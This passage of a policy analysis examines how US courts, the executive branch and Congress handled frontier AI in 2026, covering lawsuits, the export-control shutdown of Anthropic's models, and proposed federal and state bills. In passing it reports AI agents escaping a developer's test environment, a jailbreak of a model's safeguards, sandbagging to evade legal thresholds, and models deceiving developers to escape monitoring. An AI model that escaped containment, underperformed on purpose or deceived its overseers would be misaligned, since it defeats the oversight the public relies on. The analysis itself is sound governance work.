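| Eight states, in separate suits, October 14 | OpenAI | ChatGPT harms children, and OpenAI misled consumers about its safety | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages |
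| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Developing and deploying the most advanced AI is an unlawful business practice | A halt to new models |
| California, November 16 | OpenAI | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | Court orders, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

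All of these suits are at an early stage. No defendant in the nonprofits' case had responded by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The suits rely mainly on consumer protection and unfair competition laws, which legislators wrote broadly to cover all kinds of businesses. California also alleges public nuisance, an old claim for interference with rights that a community shares. The suits support Dickinson's view that plaintiffs can use existing law against new technology, though it is still unknown whether they can win with it.

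California's suit comes closest to the dangers specific to frontier AI because it concerns agents that escaped a test. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that California had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In a negligence case, that objection would not be a complete defense, for the reason courts gave in the elevator cases.

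The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. California law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled consumers, the total would be $5 billion. The orders California wants may matter more than the money, because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests models before anyone else is hurt.

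Some of the eight states' demands also concern future AI development. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits made a much broader request, asking the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

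These requests should worry people who defend legislative slowness out of fear of hasty rules. A single judge, with no expert staff and only the evidence the parties chose to present, could in principle impose a pause that Congress never voted for. This is unlikely, but if Congress does not set limits on frontier development, plaintiffs will keep asking courts to do so.

### How long a rule takes

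California moved quickly at first. It announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. A ruling that establishes what other developers must do will take much longer.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), 42 attorneys general took part in the states' litigation against Meta, which began in 2023. The case settled about three years later. A suit over a 2018 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier and killed its driver, began in 2019 and settled in 2024, just before trial. Neither settlement created a rule that binds other companies.

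If California's suit takes three to five years to reach a judgment and an appeal takes one or two more, an appellate ruling would come between late 2030 and late 2033. This is a rough estimate from two cases. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in 2027, most of its duties would probably take effect sooner, even with its slow phase-in, so in this instance legislating would be faster than relying on case-by-case law.

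A judge could issue a temporary order much earlier, and lawsuits can change companies' behavior without any ruling. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, when it already faced private suits and Florida's case. Meta urged its competitors to adopt safety measures like those in its settlement. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, wrote that courts and consumer protection law were working, "maybe not as fast as some would like". That is a fair defense for discrimination and consumer fraud, where courts already have many precedents, but a poor one for dangers that may arrive before the first appeal ends.

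### What liability needs from a legislature

Disclosure is the clearest gap in liability. Each side can demand evidence from the other once a suit begins, but somebody first has to know enough to sue. Even a state with subpoena power may struggle to get information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some heavily limited records, though OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A statute requiring companies to report incidents and preserve their records would make justified lawsuits more likely.

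Courts can develop the duty of care themselves, so it depends less on legislation, but a statute could save years of uncertainty. It could also reduce developers' fear of lawsuits, which the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue can discourage useful work when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator. In some cases they would exempt companies that meet a safety standard from liability, and in others only reduce the penalty. A full exemption would be risky for frontier AI, because a company could follow an outdated standard and owe nothing for the resulting harm.

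Compulsory insurance needs a statute, or an agency with authority to require it, because courts can make a company pay for harm but cannot make a whole industry buy insurance in advance.

Liability can already address much of the harm from defamation, deceptive chatbots and ordinary injuries, and a new federal statute may add little beyond disclosure. For a catastrophe, liability would be inadequate even with all three additions, because insurers can also pay only so much and money cannot undo a permanent loss. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and companies can escape suits or run out of money. A developer should therefore have to meet basic safety requirements before an accident and still pay for harm those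 requirements fail to prevent.

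## Existing legal powers and executive action

Federal officials can already impose some safety requirements on AI companies before an accident, using statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Rinehart's case for leaving AI law mostly alone depends on these powers. If they cover the dangers of frontier AI, Congress loses little by taking its time. In June 2026 the Trump administration used these powers to force two of the most capable models off the market, a use that opponents of AI regulation did not intend.

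### What the powers cover

Rinehart counts more than 500 federal documents, but the total is a poor guide to how well the law covers frontier AI because it includes standards, advisories and notices as well as binding regulations.

Two of Rinehart's cases are better evidence. The Justice Department took action against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair use of algorithms. Existing laws covered both cases because discrimination and unfair treatment of customers were already illegal. But no statute puts an agency in charge of deciding who may use a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

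| Power | What it can do about frontier AI | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (FTC and the states) | Punish false safety claims and unfair practices | Require approval before release |
| Product recall (several agencies) | Remove unsafe cars, medical devices and consumer goods that contain AI | Clearly cover a general-purpose model that people use online |
| Export controls (Commerce Department) | Stop companies from sending model weights or technical knowledge to foreigners | Restrict Americans' use, or retrieve weights that are already public |
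| Procurement (agencies that buy AI) | Set conditions for government contracts | Bind a company that does not want the government's business |
| Emergency economic powers (president) | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency | Restrict "informational materials", which may include AI output |
| Defense Production Act (president) | Make companies report on work that matters to national defense | Set general safety standards for AI |

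The president, acting alone, can reverse most uses of these powers. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Officials can also use procurement to punish a company. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

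Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of these models once they publish the weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

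### Automated vehicles as a test

Automated vehicles are a longer-running example of an agency acting while Congress did not. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act. A Senate committee approved a similar bill the next month, but several senators thought its safety protections were too weak, and it never reached a floor vote. Both bills lapsed in January 2019.

The House bill would have required manufacturers to explain to the government how they were addressing safety, and barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles. It would eventually have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year, instead of 2,500, that did not meet standards written for human drivers.

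In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered about 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The agency did not need a new law or a formal rule, because a 1966 statute already let it demand information from manufacturers and fine those that refused.

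The order produced information that nobody had collected nationally. In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving more fully automated vehicles. NHTSA could also punish dishonest reports. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty.

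But the order set no standard for how safe a vehicle had to be. Companies did not have to report how far their vehicles had driven, so the agency could not calculate crash rates. Some carmakers received crash data automatically while others depended on customers' complaints, which made comparisons misleading. After the San Francisco crash, California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads by suspending the company's state permits. The 2017 House bill might have weakened that state power, so one can reasonably argue that its failure did some good.

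The crash reports support Rinehart's view that old law can substitute for a new statute. However, NHTSA could move quickly in 2021 only because Congress had given it broad power over carmakers in 1966. No agency has similar power over AI developers. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business, and it has investigated partnerships among large AI companies, but it is not a safety regulator and cannot recall a model.

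### The June order and the export controls

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April helped prompt Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The order directed the National Security Agency to lead classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", a term it did not define. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that this would hold back innovation.

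The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" without naming a statute, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump could not lawfully have required a license without a statute to support it. The order's legal basis is therefore fairly secure, but only as long as companies are free to refuse.

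Ten days later, the administration showed what might happen to companies that refused. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version open to the public. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

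The two sides disagree about the danger. A researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little basis for assessing it.

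Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license and takes effect without public notice. The department had sent such letters fairly often to block chip sales to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), nobody had used them so broadly before.

The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows "interim controls" on technology essential to national security. It did not identify the military-intelligence use at issue or explain why a rule about certain countries should cover every foreigner.

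The main legal dispute is over whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. That could cover a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights, but an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology is not a release, and has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

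Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the rules do not treat sharing a program's runnable version with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled information. But the order covered every answer, not only dangerous ones. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Many members evidently doubted that existing law went that far, although one chamber's vote does not settle what the law means.

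On June 26, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again, as Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on July 1, after 19 days. The company Legion Legaltech had challenged the directive in court on June 23. Because the restrictions ended eight days later, a judge may never have to decide whether they were legal.

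### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The company said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

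The request had no legal force of its own. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. This inference is reasonable, though OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was sensible.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the testing framework that the June order required, then declined to publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organizations had been approved for access to models, with no published criteria for approval. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to the document (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

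### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

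The task force is also building a system for companies to report security breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems to the government. Its leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). NHTSA could fine a carmaker that failed to report a crash, but the task force has no such power. It would have to rely on bad publicity or ask another part of the government to act.

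On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord. By December 31 each company is to hire an outside auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

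The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could sign a contract on December 31 and still have no findings a year later.

### How delay moves decisions to the executive

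These events support an argument against legislative slowness that does not depend on whether AI outpaces the law:

1. If a model looks dangerous enough, somebody in government will act against it, whether or not Congress has passed a law for the purpose.
2. Without such a law, officials will use powers meant for something else, or informal pressure.
3. Those powers lack suitable standards, deadlines and rights of appeal.
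4. A slow Congress therefore changes who makes the decision and how, but does not prevent it.

The first premise looks strong after June, when the Trump administration forced a company to withdraw its best models despite having opposed AI regulation and scrapped its predecessor's rules. An administration less hostile to regulation would probably have been at least as willing to act.

The second premise also fits 2026, when Axios' *AI+ Government* described Congress as "frozen on AI" while the administration intervened case by case. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson described this pattern in 1952, writing that inaction by Congress may "enable, if not invite, measures on independent presidential responsibility". But he joined the majority in ruling that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, so a president who acts without Congress can still lose in court.

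The third premise is only partly true. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption or the performance of computer hardware, while the government kept its testing methods secret. Without waiting for Congress, the administration could have told AI developers which capabilities would trigger a review. It chose not to, so congressional delay explains only part of the secrecy.

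### Speed against secrecy

Executive action can be taken and reversed quickly. The Commerce Department stopped public access to two models in one evening, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, even a week's delay could have been harmful. The government also reversed itself in 19 days, while Congress and the courts took 25 years to correct the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That quick reversal is a strong argument for executive action for anyone who fears lock-in.

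The June order may also prove useful later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable mandatory system would need to be built on a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, agrees that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

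But an official who can lift a restriction in 19 days can also impose it again without warning. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Anthropic's models lost access overnight and had no way of knowing when it would return. Madison warned about this kind of instability, and legislators at least have to debate and vote before they change a law.

Critics of regulation complained about this too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and said the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

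The charge of uneven treatment is harder to assess. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern was not only with Anthropic. The administration says it first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and Anthropic refused. The companies' different responses may explain some of the difference in treatment, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell how much.

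Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours, even though the letter's legal basis was weak. That weakness left the next company unsure whether the government could do the same again. A similar letter might also fail when the government needs it most, if a company with a truly dangerous model challenged it in court and won.

Export controls have a more basic limitation. They govern what foreigners receive, and restricting access to a finished product would do little to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. A president could use the Defense Production Act to require reports about such an accident, but none of the federal powers in the table clearly lets an agency set safety rules for testing inside a company.

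An executive order also cannot supply the money and staff for a permanent regulator. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new tests. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government cannot build expertise in days or even months, so it should begin before an emergency. On this view, delay is harmful even if nobody yet knows which rules the experts should enforce.

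### Whether a statute would have changed the outcome

The June shutdown weakens one defense of legislative slowness. Some people opposed AI legislation because they feared licensing, but something close to licensing happened without a law. The audits and incident reports in the July FRONTIER Act would have been more predictable than the shutdown.

An earlier statute would not necessarily have prevented the shutdown. The 2025 moratorium would have restricted the states without changing Commerce's export powers. A law requiring audits and incident reports would not have changed those powers either, unless it expressly limited them. Such a law might have given officials better evidence about the jailbreak, or an established way to discuss it with Anthropic, but Lutnick could still have sent the letter.

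A statute could even strengthen the executive. The MONITOR Act, for example, would write pre-release approval into law. People who distrust the president might prefer a legally doubtful power that a court can strike down to a clear one that it would probably uphold. The ruling on the supply chain designation shows that courts can sometimes restrain the executive, but they are less help against a request like the one OpenAI received, because the company complied and there was no order to challenge.

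Clear authority is safer if it comes with limits. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration uses any law to restrict a model. De Mooy would set a deadline for each review and let the company release its model if the government missed it.

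Congress would learn little by waiting to require written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal, but it would need more time to decide which capabilities should trigger a review.

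## Laws written to be revised

A statute that Congress could easily correct would be much less risky than a permanent one. In the worked example on waiting, acting at once became the better choice when Congress could repeal a law that did not fit. Some supporters of legislation therefore think Congress does not have to choose between acting early and waiting. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation predicts that the private verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act would let oversight "evolve as fast as the technology".

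Legislators have at least five ways to make a law easier to revise. They can write broad standards, delegate the details to an agency, set an expiry date, make duties depend on a future event, or limit the law to gathering information. Each leaves a later decision to somebody else, who may also get it wrong. A law can be too weak as well as too strict, so it also matters which of these mistakes each method corrects.

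### Broad standards

A broad standard sets a goal and leaves companies to decide how to meet it, so it is less likely to become obsolete. The July FRONTIER Act would have required private verifiers to judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to "acceptable levels". The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined "acceptable levels" as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a definition that would fit almost any future kind of AI.

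The standard would also allow some bad decisions. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass even if its developer had refused to buy a $20 million safeguard that would have halved the risk, because the standard compares total benefits with total risk. In a negligence case, that refusal would count against the company.

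Two honest verifiers could also disagree about whether the chance of disaster was 1 percent or 10 percent, and the model would fail at 10 percent. A standard this broad depends on the verifiers who apply it, and developers choose and pay them.

### Delegation to an agency

An agency can tighten or loosen a rule without a new vote in Congress, but only if Congress has given it that power. The July bill would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, and would have required a review of those requirements at least once a year. The Under Secretary would also have reviewed the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years.

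However, the Under Secretary could only have raised those thresholds, which would have narrowed the law's coverage. The bill required them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but if better methods let a developer build such a model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the office could not have lowered the threshold to include it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate models below its threshold.

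Delegation also fails when an agency lacks the staff to do its work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs that the July bill would have given the Under Secretary, including licensing the verifiers, reviewing incident reports, deciding which changes to a model count as substantial, and advising on emergency orders. If the office fell behind on these, companies would have legal duties but no working rules.

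In March 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but left an agency to define which companies and incidents the requirement covered. Four years later the agency still had not finished the rule, so the requirement had not taken effect.

A deadline can make a staff shortage more harmful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. If companies submitted ten models and the center could finish only six reviews in time, companies could release the other four without a completed review. De Mooy's idea of letting companies proceed when the government is late has the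 same weakness, although it protects them from endless reviews.

The institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. With so few labs, a modest budget could prevent much of the trouble with delegation, but Congress has to provide it.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It reduces the risk that an outdated law will survive because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it. But it also gives opponents a second chance to defeat a good law, since they can block the renewal vote instead of winning a majority for repeal.

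Congress passed the federal assault weapons ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let it expire in 2004. If an AI law expires every three years and its supporters have a 70 percent chance of winning each renewal, its chance of surviving three renewals is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Expiry dates are worthwhile only if bad laws are much less likely than good ones to win renewal.

Even a law with broad support can lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on September 30, 2025, after Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for it, resisted a straightforward renewal. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections were still helping to delay a long-term renewal.

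Renewal can also become too easy. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire. By then, agencies had built their work around those powers, much as companies build products around a rule.

The effect of a sunset clause depends on which part of the law expires. If the safety duties expire, companies that dislike them need only wait. The three-year limit in the June draft of the Great American AI Act applied to its preemption of state laws. Companies that wanted to keep that preemption would have had to return to Congress, where legislators could have demanded stronger duties in exchange. For people who fear weak regulation, a sunset on preemption alone is therefore much safer than a sunset on the whole law.

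### Conditional provisions

A conditional provision is a rule that a legislature enacts now but that takes effect only after a stated event or measurement. For example, Congress could require stricter security once a model reached a certain score on a test of hacking ability. Companies would not have to guard against a danger that might never appear, and if it did appear, the rule would apply without the wait for a new law.

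Leicht thinks the idea is elegant in theory but would work very badly in practice. One objection is that nobody can yet measure AI well enough. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, companies cannot predict when their duties will begin, and if a particular test decides, they can manipulate it. A developer might train a model to do well on the test, or make a highly capable model deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) to keep it outside the law. Anthropic has had trouble telling whether its own models had crossed its thresholds, which supports the measurement objection.

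Leicht's other objection is political. Legislators want to show voters that they have dealt with a problem, but a conditional law may do nothing for years. Leicht thinks such laws suit subjects that the public mostly ignores, so growing concern about AI makes this objection stronger than it was in 2025.

Some conditions can be checked without testing a model. The July FRONTIER Act placed heavier duties on larger developers. The highest tier covered those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The bill counted affiliated companies together and included later fine-tuning in a model's computation, so a developer could not easily avoid its duties by splitting up its business or its training. Accountants can check revenue and spending, but spending is a better measure of a company's size than of how dangerous its models are.

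The bill's emergency power had a much vaguer condition. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". To limit mistakes, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and a company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. These provisions answer some of Leicht's concern about uncertainty. But the two periods together come to 135 days, seven times as long as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

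Some useful conditions are easy to check and give companies nothing to manipulate. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supported the July bill but wanted Congress to delay preemption until the federal replacements for state laws were ready. The bill gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks, and AVERI's condition would have kept state duties in force during that year.

### Laws that only gather information

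Congress can also require companies to disclose information without restricting what they build. Such a law makes legislators less likely to underestimate a danger or overestimate it. If the requirement proves unnecessary, it does little harm, since it only adds some paperwork and doesn't keep a useful product off the market, as a ban might.

The July bill was more demanding in this respect than the June draft. It added a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring to the list of reportable incidents, which also included theft of a model's weights and loss of control. None of these incidents had to cause harm to be reportable.

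But a report is useful only if someone can investigate and act on it. Under the July bill, only the very largest developers would have had verifiers, who would have had 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would then have been required to consider an emergency order, but not to issue one.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows what can happen to an investigative body without a statute. President Biden's administration set it up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, and in 2024 the board published a critical report on security failures at Microsoft. It could not compel companies to give evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Congress could have made such a body harder to abolish and given it subpoena power without setting any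 rules for how companies must protect their systems.

Leicht supports transparency rules but considers them politically weak. Legislators who call AI an enormous danger and then propose only reporting requirements give potential allies little to campaign for. A modest law might also satisfy Congress, and then nobody would act on what the reports reveal.

### The three state laws

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on disclosure and broad standards. Each requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but lets them decide much of what the plan contains. According to CSIS, all three now define a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

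| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main scope | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
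| Outside checks | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they use them | Same as California | Yearly independent audits |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Between $1 million and $3 million |
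| Built-in review | Yearly recommendations to legislators on the law's definitions | Yearly reports from a new state office | Audits of companies, but not of the law |

Illinois's audit requirement is the first state requirement of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS recounts that earlier versions of the New York and California laws also included outside evaluation. New York legislators removed it after fierce opposition, and California legislators added it in July 2025 and then removed it.

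Illinois acted last and got the strictest requirement for outside checks, which fits the argument that waiting helps legislators write better laws. But Illinois built on the other states' work, and it would have had much less to copy if they had waited too.

California's SB 53 has a modest built-in review. The state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update terms such as "frontier model", but only legislators can make the changes. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, also without the power to bring them under the law. CSIS calls this kind of procedure slower but more democratic than the EU's. It is a reasonable choice for a state that can amend its laws quickly, as New York did before the RAISE Act took effect, but a much worse one for Congress.

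The penalties are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June federal draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million. The July bill kept that limit and added fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

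### From the July bill to the December proposals

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which still listed it as pending in committee in September. By early December, Congress had three more proposals, including Trahan's revision of the bill. The table compares them with the July version, using Hashim and colleagues' comparison for the December proposals. A dash means that their comparison gives no start date.

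| Proposal | Who sets safety standards | Who can block a model | How the rules are updated | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Companies, within minimum federal requirements | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Yearly review of requirements, and review of thresholds every two years | One year after enactment for most duties of large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nobody sets binding federal standards, but private verifiers assess models | The federal government | A Commerce regulator runs the evaluation system | – |
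| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator decides what to approve, with help from private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval | The regulator runs the evaluation system | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government | Commerce Secretary | The regulator can also limit how fast capabilities grow | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Preemption changed the most. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office wrote that it was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Its summary gives no end date for the bar, although Ripon Advance described it as lasting three years. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called the act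 "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The proposals also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The July bill would let a company release its model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophe, while the MONITOR Act would block the release of an advanced model until the government approved it. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore leave the public exposed under the July bill, but would keep useful models off the market under the MONITOR Act.

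The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could require developers to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. This broad discretion would let the government respond to a kind of AI that legislators have not foreseen, but it would also let an administration impose or lift a severe restriction without asking Congress.

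Under the July bill, the emergency procedure was to be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause had been law at the time of the June shutdown, Commerce could not have openly used export controls for that purpose, though it might have claimed to be protecting national security instead.

### Whether waiting improved the bills

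For people who want strong safeguards and state authority, the December proposals are better than the July bill, which had already improved on the June draft. The group Public Knowledge had objected to the draft's broad preemption, and Trahan's office says the sponsors rewrote the bill in response and won the group's support. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July version the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. A statute passed in early June would not have included these corrections.

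Revision did not always make the proposals stronger. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving them no way to report violations. Hashim also judged Anthropic's October draft weaker than the July bill. Waiting gave everyone, including companies that wanted less regulation, more time to influence the text.

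The other reading is that frightening events improved the bills, while delay only left the public exposed. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support a federal bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed, in a statement published by Trahan's office, to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In November, Don Beyer, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited recent incidents and experts' warnings as reasons for urgency.

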